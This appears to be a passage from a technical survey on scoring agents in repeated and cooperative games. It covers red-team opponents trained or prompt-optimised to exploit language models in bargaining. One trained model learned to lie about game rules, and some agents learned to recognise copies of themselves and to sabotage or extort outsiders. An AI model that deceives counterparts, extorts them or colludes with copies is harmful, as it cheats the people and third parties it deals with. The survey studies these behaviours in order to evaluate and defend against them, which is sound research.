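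An evaluator can train a counterpart in the same way, but the result is harder to interpret than in a zero-sum game, where a poorly trained adversary can only make the tested policy look safer than it is. In a repeated dilemma, poor training can make the estimated commitment payoff too low or too high. Tit-for-tat would score 9 instead of 30 against a counterpart that never learned to cooperate with it, and unconditional cooperation would score 30 instead of 0 against one that never learned to exploit it. An evaluator who does several training runs should therefore keep the run in which the counterpart earned the most for itself, rather than the run in which the tested policy scored lowest.

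### Extortion

Some policies that do well against self-interested counterparts take most of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson call them extortionate. An extortioner keeps its surplus at a fixed multiple of the other player's, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) measures each player's surplus relative to the payoff that player could guarantee itself, which is 1 per round in this game.

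The table shows how an extortioner enforces a multiple of three. It decides whether to cooperate by looking only at the previous round.

| Who cooperated last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the counterpart's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the counterpart | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
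| Neither | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each probability in the last column is 1/26 of the number in the middle column, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. Over a long game, the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates approaches a constant, so the amounts contributed by the middle column must average zero. The numbers in that column must therefore average zero too, which means that the extortioner's average surplus is three times the counterpart's.

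The counterpart can raise its payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the counterpart averages 1.91. Tit-for-tat, which Press and Dyson identify as the fair case with a multiple of one, would give both players 3. With a multiple of five, the extortioner gets 3.94 and the counterpart 1.59. As the multiple grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33, but the counterpart's approaches 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game.

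Extortion therefore has a higher commitment payoff than tit-for-tat. It also guarantees an average payoff of at least 1, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. The two players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every round, so their averages can't both be below 1. Because of the fixed multiple, if one average were below 1, the other would be too, so neither can be. An agent could come first by both measures while leaving its counterparts with a quarter of the surplus.

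Extortion does badly against a copy of itself, because each player would need three times the other's surplus. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player averages 1. The game of Chicken shows the same pattern more simply. In the version that Powers and colleagues use, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 4, and the driver who swerves earns 1. Each earns 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. Always going straight has a commitment payoff of 4, the highest in the game, because a self-interested driver who knows the policy will swerve. But two drivers who both follow this policy crash and earn 0 each.

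Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether extortion is profitable. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous ones. People refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, which cost them money and cost the extortioner more. A self-interested best responder would cooperate fully, so the commitment payoff overstates how well extortion does with people who care about fairness.

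A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. A plausible explanation is that people resist in the hope of changing the other player's behaviour, and see no point in resisting a program that can't change. Press and Dyson make a similar argument about an extortioner who sets a strategy and then leaves it unchanged.

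### Harm to third parties

The commitment payoff counts only what the tested agent earns. An evaluator could also report the counterpart's payoff, which would distinguish extortion (3.73 and 1.91) from tit-for-tat (3 and 3). Like the commitment payoff, this figure would depend only on the policy and the game, apart from ties. However, it would not measure harm to people outside the game.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two sellers who compete for a buyer by setting prices. The first seller deploys a learning algorithm that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price in hindsight. The second seller optimises its own revenue against that algorithm. They prove that both sellers end up with at least a fixed fraction of what a monopolist could charge. The fraction in the proof is small, but their numerical evidence suggests the true fraction is about 0.74 or higher.

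The second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution and ignore what the first one does, so neither seller has to threaten the other. A test against a self-interested counterpart would give the first seller's algorithm a good score, and reporting the second seller's revenue would make the result look even better, since both do well. All of that revenue comes from the buyer, who isn't a player. An evaluator who cares about the buyer has to add the buyer's losses to the score or include the buyer in the game.

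### Using several criteria at once

If each measure rewards some bad policies, an agent could be required to pass several. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three criteria for agents that learn during a repeated game. Each concerns the agent's average payoff, which must come within a small margin of a target, with high probability, after a reasonable number of rounds:

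- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a chosen class, the agent earns as much as a best response to that opponent would.
- **Compatibility.** With a copy of itself, the agent earns at least as much as it would in the worst equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- **Safety.** Against any opponent at all, the agent earns at least the highest payoff that any policy can guarantee.

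Powers and colleagues later strengthened compatibility to require that two copies playing each other reach an outcome where no other outcome is better for one without being worse for the other. The table applies this later version to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using long-run average payoffs, and includes targeted optimality for two classes of opponent.

| Criterion | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
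|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Compatibility | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Targeted optimality, against opponents that ignore the past | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Targeted optimality, against tit-for-tat | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Safety covers every opponent, and compatibility tests the agent only against itself. Only targeted optimality requires an evaluator to choose a set of counterparts, and that choice reverses all three results. Against an opponent that ignores the past, the best response is always to defect, so tit-for-tat fails because it earns 3 from an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 5. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate, so unconditional defection fails.

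Powers and Shoham made the class of opponents a parameter because no agent can learn to play well against arbitrarily complex opponents, whose past behaviour may not help predict what they will do next. A designer therefore has to guess which opponents are likely and protect the agent in case the guess is wrong. This is sensible for building an agent, but it makes a pass or fail on targeted optimality depend on the chosen class, so the result is not population-independent. Beyond the formal criteria, they also ran a tournament among eleven algorithms, and its averages depend on which algorithms they included.

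Both population-independent criteria have weaknesses. An agent known to be safe invites bullying. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee a payoff of 1 by swerving, so a safe agent facing a driver who always goes straight has to start swerving, and that driver gets 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe learning algorithms can never be best responses to each other in this game.

An extortioner would fail the compatibility criterion, because its copies average 1 each when they could average 3. But compatibility tests only how an agent treats copies of itself, and an agent may be able to recognise them. The algorithm of Powers and colleagues recognises its copies by playing one fixed action for a set number of rounds and then another, a sequence that other agents are unlikely to produce by chance. An agent could use the same signal to cooperate with its copies and extort everyone else,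 and still satisfy both safety and compatibility.

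## Language models tested against trained self-interested opponents

Nobody can calculate an exact best response to a language model, because the model may react differently to every possible message. Evaluators can instead train an opponent to maximize its own payoff against the model, and use the model's payoff against that opponent to estimate the model's commitment payoff. Piche and colleagues did this for two OpenAI models and for agents they had trained to resist exploitation.

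### Three games in which greed pays

All three of their games last ten rounds. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs per round as in the previous section. Language models' training data probably includes discussions of this game, so the prompt never names it and calls the two actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. The players value at least one type of item differently. They state at the same time how many of each type they want. If their demands for a type exceed the supply, they share it in proportion to those demands. Two players who each take the types they value more than the other does and halve the rest average 127.5 points a round, while two who demand everything average 82.5.

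In Trust-and-Split, players divide ten coins, and the game adds communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state their demands. The same sharing rule applies. Both players see the hands and demands before the next round. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, each averages 27.5.

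An agent that demands everything has the highest guaranteed payoff in both splitting games. It always gets at least half of each type of item, and no policy can get more than half against an opponent that demands everything. A test against hostile counterparts would therefore rank greedy agents first, much as it favours unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Ordinary training leads to greed

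Piche and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with each model playing against itself. Their method runs groups of games that share the same random draws, and makes a model's actions more likely if they led to a higher reward than in the group's other games. Each player learns only from its own reward.

Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially got higher payoffs than they would have from mutual defection, but they lost this advantage during training. In Split No-Comm, they learned to demand every item, including those the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

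### An opponent trained against a fixed model

The researchers then used the same method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort and did not learn during the test. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards widened as training continued. Piche and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs and present them as curves, without stating final payoffs.

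The Qwen model had learned to lie about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and should get most of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of checking them. A similar opponent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, though this experiment was run only once.

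The opponent gains little by exploiting the other player. If it took every coin in every round, it would average 55 points a round, because the coins are worth 100 to it in half the rounds and 10 in the other half. Honest cooperation would give it 50. Complete exploitation therefore earns it only 5 more points a round, while the other player loses 50, but a self-interested opponent will still take the 5 points if nothing deters it.

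### Agents trained to retaliate

Advantage Alignment is a training method meant to produce agents that cooperate but retaliate against greed. It adds a term to each learning update. The term reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has done worse. Piche and colleagues used this method to train Qwen agents against current and earlier versions of themselves.

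The table shows average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's payoff first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative agents were trained on the sum of both players' rewards, while the greedy agents received ordinary training.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
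| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents earn almost as much as any policy can guarantee (82.5 and 27.5). They also exploit agents that always cooperate. The averages for each splitting game cover eight training runs, two of which produced greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, leaving out those two runs would raise the average that copies earn against each other from 41.6 to about 46.

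Piche and colleagues also trained new opponents against the fixed Advantage Alignment agents, because a greedy agent from ordinary training may not be the best at exploiting them. These opponents learned to cooperate and earned no more than the agents they faced. This may be because an opponent in Trust-and-Split gains at most 10 points by cheating in one round, but earns an average of 22.5 points less than it would from cooperation if a round of mutual greed follows.

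This is good evidence that retaliation can protect an agent, but the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is uneven. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained for the test game, while GPT-OSS-120B had only a prompt. Opponents also trained for about 12 hours per run against the Advantage Alignment agents, compared with 56 hours against GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model's slower replies probably explain part of that difference, but the opponents' failure to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents would be stronger evidence after a longer search.

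An agent that always demands everything also resists exploitation, but it earns only 27.5 points a round against a self-interested opponent in Trust-and-Split. An evaluator should therefore look at what the fixed agent earns as well as the gap between the two players.

### Bargaining against newer models

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested more recent models against a kind of opponent that takes fewer resources to build, because they optimised its prompt instead of its weights. Their program generates variations of a prompt, plays each one against the fixed model, keeps those that earn the most profit and repeats the process, without a judge to label any tactic as an attack.

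In the bargaining game, two players make offers and counteroffers on how to divide 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30 if they reach a deal. A deal therefore creates a total profit of 40, and no deal gives both players 0. The table shows the opponent's average profit over 20 games before and after the search. The last column is 40 minus the opponent's average profit after the search, which is the most the fixed model can have earned on average.

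| Fixed model | Opponent's profit before | Opponent's profit after | Model's own profit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |

Before the search, the opponent earned about half the available profit from every model. The range across the six models was less than 2 points before the search and nearly 26 points after it. GPT-OSS-120B was the easiest to exploit after the search, although it had initially seemed slightly harder to exploit than most of the others. GPT-5.2 was the hardest to exploit, but its result is uncertain, as the 95 per cent interval for the opponent's profit runs from roughly 25 to 53.

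Five of the six models lost money on average, although any of them could have earned 0 by rejecting every offer. An opponent seeking only its own profit pushed these five below the payoff they could have guaranteed against anyone. They fall short whether they are judged against hostile or self-interested counterparts, so the usual difficulty of choosing between the two matters less here.

Wang and colleagues then turned the successful attacks into short rules for the fixed model's prompt, and most of those attacks stopped working. A new search might still find attacks that the rules don't cover, as happened with KataGo's defences.

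### Opponents that influence learning

All of these tests keep the tested model fixed. Some models may keep learning from their interactions, which gives an opponent another way to profit. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to influence how its counterpart learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi studied this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), using two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters.

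One copy, the naive learner, sees the previous round and updates its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also sees a running count of past outcomes, and updates its weights only after the naive learner has updated five times. The shaper's training therefore rewards it for changing the naive learner's play in ways that raise the shaper's later payoffs. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average payoffs per round.

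| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 and mutual defection gives 1. The naive learner ended up cooperating almost every time while the shaper defected. The learner did far worse than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1 even against a perfect best response.

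Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with a value of 0, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The naive learner's loss of 0.99 means its final policy was almost as exploitable as possible. Two naive learners playing each other average about 0, so a match between them doesn't reveal this vulnerability in their training method. These scores reflect both the learning procedure and the shaper that influenced it, so they can't be attributed to Gemma 2 alone.

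Shaping need not hurt the other player. In the stag hunt, both players earn 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare is safer but earns less than sharing a stag. Naive learners settled on hares in 90 per cent of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to the stag because that was best for the shaper too.

### How the opponent's training changes the score

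A fixed model can look safe until its opponent has trained for long enough. If Piche and colleagues had stopped after 100 training steps, they would have found GPT-OSS-120B exploitable but probably not GPT-5 nano. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw a similar delay when they trained a Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller. The buyer quickly learned to make very low offers, but then the seller kept walking away. The buyer's reward stalled, then rose again as it learned to keep the seller talking.

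How much exploitation a test finds also depends on the opponent's size and its learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 sellers of four sizes against two fixed buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them on two others, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The score runs from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best possible contract. At the lower of two learning rates, training raised the smallest seller's score by 0.001 and the largest seller's by 0.078. Tripling the rate raised the smallest seller's gain to 0.037. An evaluator who had only the smallest seller's first run might have concluded that the buyers could not be exploited.

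The largest seller gained almost the same at both learning rates, 0.078 and 0.080, but the buyers lost 0.072 at the lower rate and only 0.039 at the higher one. At the higher rate, more of the seller's gain came from contracts that were better for both sides combined. So two opponents can serve their own interests equally well and do very different amounts of harm. The advice to keep the training run in which the opponent earned the most would hardly distinguish these two runs, even though the estimate of the buyer's loss is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once at each rate, and the runs differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the difference.

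An opponent's skill does not always carry over to models it wasn't trained against. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues was not trained against GPT-5.4, yet it captured a larger share of the bargaining range from a GPT-5.4 seller than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, with average rewards of 0.41 and 0.18. But when Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the original learning rate, its advantage was mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers used in training. It scored 0.175 higher against that model than against Claude Sonnet 5. A low score by an opponent trained against other models is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

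Evaluators also can't count on an untrained model to work out a good response during the test. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two Gemini 2.5 Flash models negotiate 20 times with access to the history of their earlier negotiations. In most pairings, the agent whose results they tracked did about as well at the end as at the start.

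### How the prompt and the game change the score

The tested system consists of a model and its instructions, and changing the instructions can greatly change the result. The trained Qwen3 buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 from a seller with neutral instructions. It earned 0.70 when the same seller model was instructed to beg, 0.50 when it was instructed to be insulting, and 0.12 when it was instructed to refuse nearly all offers. A developer could use instructions to refuse offers to make a model look hard to exploit, but the model would also miss profitable deals.

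The names of the actions can affect which player does better. As a check on their shaping results, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners on Chicken and gave one extra information about past rounds. The better-informed player averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, the better-informed player averaged 1.00 and the other 3.00. The new letters had changed how the model played at the start of training, which determined who learned to swerve.

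The choice of game determines which weaknesses an opponent can find. The lie that worked on GPT-OSS-120B requires messages, so neither the disguised prisoner's dilemma nor Split No-Comm could have revealed it. Defences can also be specific to a game. Piche and colleagues found that prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

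Many negotiation studies still compare models by having them play one another, as the Concordia contest did with its finalists. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested all 25 buyer-seller pairings of five models. No developer's system card appears to report what its model earns against an opponent trained to seek its own profit. The nearest equivalent is in security testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports how often attacks succeed in 200-attempt campaigns that use reinforcement learning, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*.

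## Sabotage as the worst case in cooperative tasks

In a bargaining game, an opponent can earn more by exploiting the tested agent. In a common-payoff game, a partner can lower the agent's score only by lowering its own. A hostile partner will do so anyway, and in many cooperative tasks one player can ruin the result for everyone. The worst-case score then depends on how much damage a partner can do, and hardly at all on how good the agent is.

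### A floor that every policy shares

Sabotage means lowering a shared payoff, and therefore one's own score, to make the tested agent score badly. A small game shows how sabotage affects a worst-case measure. Two players each choose H, T or S at the same time, and both receive the payoff given in the sabotage matrix below.

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| T | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| S | −1 | −1 | −1 |

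Without S, this is the game of the two friends choosing a café, where the guaranteed payoff distinguishes between policies. It is 0 for always playing H and 1/2 for playing H and T equally often. Once S is available, every policy gets −1 against a partner who plays it.

The commitment payoff has the opposite fault. It assumes a self-interested counterpart that knows the policy, and in a common-payoff game that counterpart is the best partner the agent could have.

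| Policy | Guaranteed payoff | Commitment payoff | Worst partner that never plays S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always T | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| H and T equally often | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always S | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three measures are population-independent, but only the last column shows that the equal mix copes best with a stranger who is trying to cooperate. To calculate that column, the evaluator had to rule out S by hand. This is easy in a table with three actions. It is harder in a game like Overcooked, where a chef can sabotage the team by standing in front of the plate dispenser, because a helpful chef sometimes has to stand there too.

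### Partners trained to be incompatible

Sabotage has also complicated efforts to train varied partners for tests. One approach, adversarial diversity, trains agents to score highly with copies of themselves and badly with one another. A low score between two skilled agents is supposed to show that they follow different conventions, but one of them may be sabotaging the game.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to be incompatible with four existing Hanabi bots. In this card game, a team can score up to 25 points, but it loses a life whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and losing a third life ends the game with a score of 0. In the simplest method, each agent played about three quarters of its games with itself and the rest with one of the bots, where the reward was reversed.

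These agents scored about 24 points with copies of themselves and almost nothing with the bot. They had learned to recognise when their partner was not a copy, and then to lose on purpose. They knowingly played between 1.14 and 2.36 unplayable cards per game, depending on the bot. They also did this with bots they had not trained against.

Cui and colleagues' own method makes it hard for the agent to tell who its partner is. At each training step, the method picks a partner at random and reinterprets the game so far as if that partner had been playing all along. Agents trained this way knowingly played unplayable cards at most 0.10 times a game. They averaged between about 2 and 9 points with the bots they were meant to differ from, so sabotage had made the simpler agents look more incompatible than their conventions alone would have.

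*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents can recognise each other through a "handshake". In Overcooked, one chef might put a plate in an odd place at the start. If the other chef picks it up, they cook normally; otherwise, the first chef sabotages the game. The handshake lowers the score very little when the two chefs share a convention.

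CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' training method, tries to discourage agents from sabotaging a game after a failed handshake. Some training games begin with a random mixture of partners and then switch without notice to self-play, so an agent that sabotages may be hurting its own team. In a game where two players try to land on the same spot on a beam, agents trained without this safeguard stepped off the beam in 16 per cent of games with a player from another convention, while agents trained with it never did.

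The safeguard does not always work. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested CoMeDi agents in a small Overcooked kitchen called "cramped room". The agents scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with a different agent. In another game, the researchers added a corner square that took 0.1 points from both players for every step that either spent there. CoMeDi agents learned to go there when paired with a different agent.

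Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the problem in general, because sabotage can occur in a game with a single move and nothing to observe. In an earlier draft, their example is a common-payoff game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The sensible conventions are (A, C) and (B, F). Players who share a convention get a payoff of 1, and players from different conventions get 0. Adversarial diversity instead produces (A, D) and (B, E), because this lowers the payoff between conventions to −1 while reducing the payoff within each by 0.1. Yet D gives a lower payoff than C, and E a lower payoff than F, whatever the other player does.

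### Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict what an adversary may do. It can still try to lower the tested agent's payoff, but its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. If *x* is the tested policy and *R* is the set of counterpart policies that pass this test, the repaired score is:

*r*(*x*) = min<sub>y ∈ R</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*)

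where *y* belongs to *R* if some policy *x′* exists to which *y* is a best response. The policy *x′* need not be the tested one. The adversary behaves like someone who would be a good partner for somebody, though perhaps not for the tested agent.

In Lauffer and colleagues' example, the tested agent chooses A or B. Both players get 1 if the adversary matches A with C or B with D, and 0 if it mismatches them. The adversary can also choose E, which always gives both players −1. An unrestricted adversary always chooses E, so the tested agent gets −1 whatever it does. A rational adversary never chooses E, because C and D always give it more. If the tested agent always plays A, the worst rational adversary plays D, which would be the right choice if the tested agent played B. The tested agent can improve its worst case by playing B more often, until it plays A and B equally often and averages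 1/2 with every rational partner.

The rule defines the admissible set from the game alone, so nobody has to collect partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the tested policy, so the rule changes nothing and the repaired score still gives exploitability.

The rationality rule also changes little in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional defection is a best response to unconditional cooperation, so the rule allows an adversary that always defects. Tit-for-tat still scores 9 and unconditional defection 10, as they did against a hostile counterpart. Lauffer and colleagues found something similar in Chicken, where their adversary always drove straight on, with or without the rule, because that is the right choice against a driver who swerves. The rule can exclude behaviour that is bad for everyone, but still allows aggression that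 would benefit the adversary against a different counterpart.

### How Rational Policy Gradient trains the adversary

Checking every possible partner is impractical in a large game. Lauffer and colleagues' training method, Rational Policy Gradient, instead uses two learners, an adversary and a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with its training partner, the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary develops behaviour that will fail with the tested agent.

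Let *θ* be the adversary's parameters and *φ* the manipulator's. When the tested agent is fixed, one round of training goes as follows:

1. A copy of the adversary plays with the manipulator and takes a learning step towards a higher reward, *θ′* = *θ* + *α*∇<sub>θ</sub>*U*(*θ*, *φ*), where *U* is the adversary's reward and *α* sets the size of the step. It may take several such steps.
2. The updated copy plays with the tested agent.
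3. The manipulator changes *φ* in the direction that lowers the tested agent's reward in those games.
4. The real adversary takes an ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

The manipulator never meets the tested agent, so *φ* affects the tested agent's reward only by changing *θ′*. The program must therefore calculate how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would change what the adversary learns. This is a form of opponent shaping, the technique that let one copy of Gemma 2 steer another's learning. After training, the evaluator discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

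For example, if the tested agent always plays H in the café game, the manipulator learns to play T. The adversary then learns to play T simply to match its training partner, so it fails to match the tested agent.

The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the tested agent and tries to cooperate in them. Without these games, the manipulator could succeed by keeping the adversary so unfamiliar with the tested agent's behaviour that the adversary did badly out of confusion.

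### A partner that walks the other way

Lauffer and colleagues used the method on an agent that had learned to play Overcooked with copies of itself in the cramped room, where it scored 240 with a copy. On their project page, they show that an adversary without the rationality rule reduced the score to zero by blocking the plate dispenser. Blocking the dispenser would have reduced any other agent's score to zero too.

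The rational adversary found a real weakness in the tested agent, which had learned to move clockwise around its partner. The adversary moved counterclockwise, each waited for the other to get out of the way, and the score fell to 4.6. Someone who had only cooked with counterclockwise partners might behave as the adversary did. An agent that could step aside would do much better with this partner, so the score can separate agents that adapt from those that don't.

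The earlier draft reports that the search found a weakness with only two of five random seeds, giving scores of 4.6 and 15.1. An evaluator who ran the search once could easily have concluded that the agent was robust.

The example also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the cramped room allows very little genuine difference in strategy. Lauffer and colleagues infer this because agents trained using adversarial diversity with the rationality rule added scored 240 there, both with themselves and with each other. But clockwise and counterclockwise movement are different strategies that clash badly. Since the agents had trained together, they may instead have learned to cope with both.

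### The same agents under different attacks

The fullest comparison uses STORM, a game in which two players collect red and green coins on a grid. When they interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Lauffer and colleagues hid each player's position from the other so that agents could not adapt by watching their partner.

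One of the seven tested agents was trained by self-play. The AT agents were trained against an adversary that minimised their reward, the PAIRED agents against one that maximised their regret, and the AD agents by adversarial diversity. RPG in a name means the agent was trained with the rationality rule. Regret here is the difference between the reward the tested agent gets with a partner and the reward an agent trained for that partner gets with it.

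| Tested agent | Reward at end of training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary minimising reward | Rational adversary maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

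The unrestricted adversary collects no coins, so every agent scores 0.0 with it. These include the AT and AD agents, which learned nothing useful because sabotage spoiled their training, and the self-play agent, which does almost perfectly with a copy of itself.

The rational adversaries do distinguish the agents, but the ranking depends on the adversary. Against the adversary that minimises reward, self-play ties for first, ahead of PAIRED-RPG by 0.96 to 0.85. Against the adversary that maximises regret, PAIRED-RPG leads self-play by 0.84 to 0.16, and self-play scores below even the plain PAIRED agent.

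The attack that aims only to minimise the tested agent's reward missed most of the self-play agent's weakness. Both attacks require a rational adversary, so if a rational partner exists that holds the agent to 0.16, a perfect search for the lowest reward would have found that partner or a worse one. The search stopped at 0.96, and a difference in what the two attacks measure can't explain that gap. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that this attack finds weaknesses "inconsistently".

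An evaluator could run both attacks and keep each method's lower score, as with trained adversaries in Go or poker. This puts PAIRED-RPG first with 0.84, followed by AT-RPG with 0.72, PAIRED with 0.42, AD-RPG with 0.25 and self-play with 0.16. A stronger attack could change the order, and the published table has no error bars.

Keeping the lower score is also riskier than in a zero-sum game, where poor training can only make the tested agent look safer than it is. In a cooperative task, poor training can also produce an adversary that isn't fully rational and lowers the score partly by sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that their method always ends with a rational policy. A useful check would be to train a fresh agent with the manipulator. If the fresh agent earns much more than the adversary does, the adversary is not a best response to the manipulator, and its low score with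 the tested agent may not count.

The result also depends on how the adversary's training games are weighted. STORM gave a weight of 0.15 to games with the tested agent and 0.85 to games with the manipulator. With these weights, the adversary will adopt a harmful habit only if it gains more than about 0.18 points with the manipulator for every point it loses with the tested agent. A partner with a weaker incentive for the same habit would still be rational, but this attack would tend to miss it. Lauffer and colleagues found that putting too much weight on games with the tested agent leaves the manipulator with no influence.

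### Sabotage that the rule still allows

The rationality rule does not exclude sabotage in the sabotage matrix. If a partner plays S, then H, T and S all yield −1, so S is a best response to itself and passes the test. Every policy's repaired score therefore remains −1. This is a calculation from the published definition, not a result that Lauffer and colleagues report.

The gap does not appear in the paper's own matrix examples because only the adversary can play the ruinous action, E. This action always yields −1, and since the tested agent cannot play it, the adversary can always do better than −1. In the sabotage matrix, either player can ruin the task, and once one has, the other's action makes no difference.

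In many cooperative tasks, one partner can make success impossible. In STORM, a partner who never collects a coin makes a match impossible, so collecting none is a best response to that partner. Taken literally, the rule would still let an adversary hold all seven agents to 0.

The positive scores in the table must therefore come partly from the training method. In the sabotage matrix, S never gives a higher payoff than H or T, whatever the manipulator does, so the adversary never has a reason to prefer it. The games with the tested agent also help, because they favour cooperation when the adversary would otherwise be indifferent. The method works better than its definition, which makes it harder to say exactly what quantity it estimates.

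One possible fix is to require the adversary's policy to be a strict best response, meaning the only best response to some partner's policy. H is the only best response to H, and T to T, but S is never the only best response to anything. Without S, always playing H scores 0 and the equal mix scores 1/2, as they should. The rule also excludes every mixture of H and T, but this doesn't affect the scores, because the worst partner for any tested policy is always one of the pure actions.

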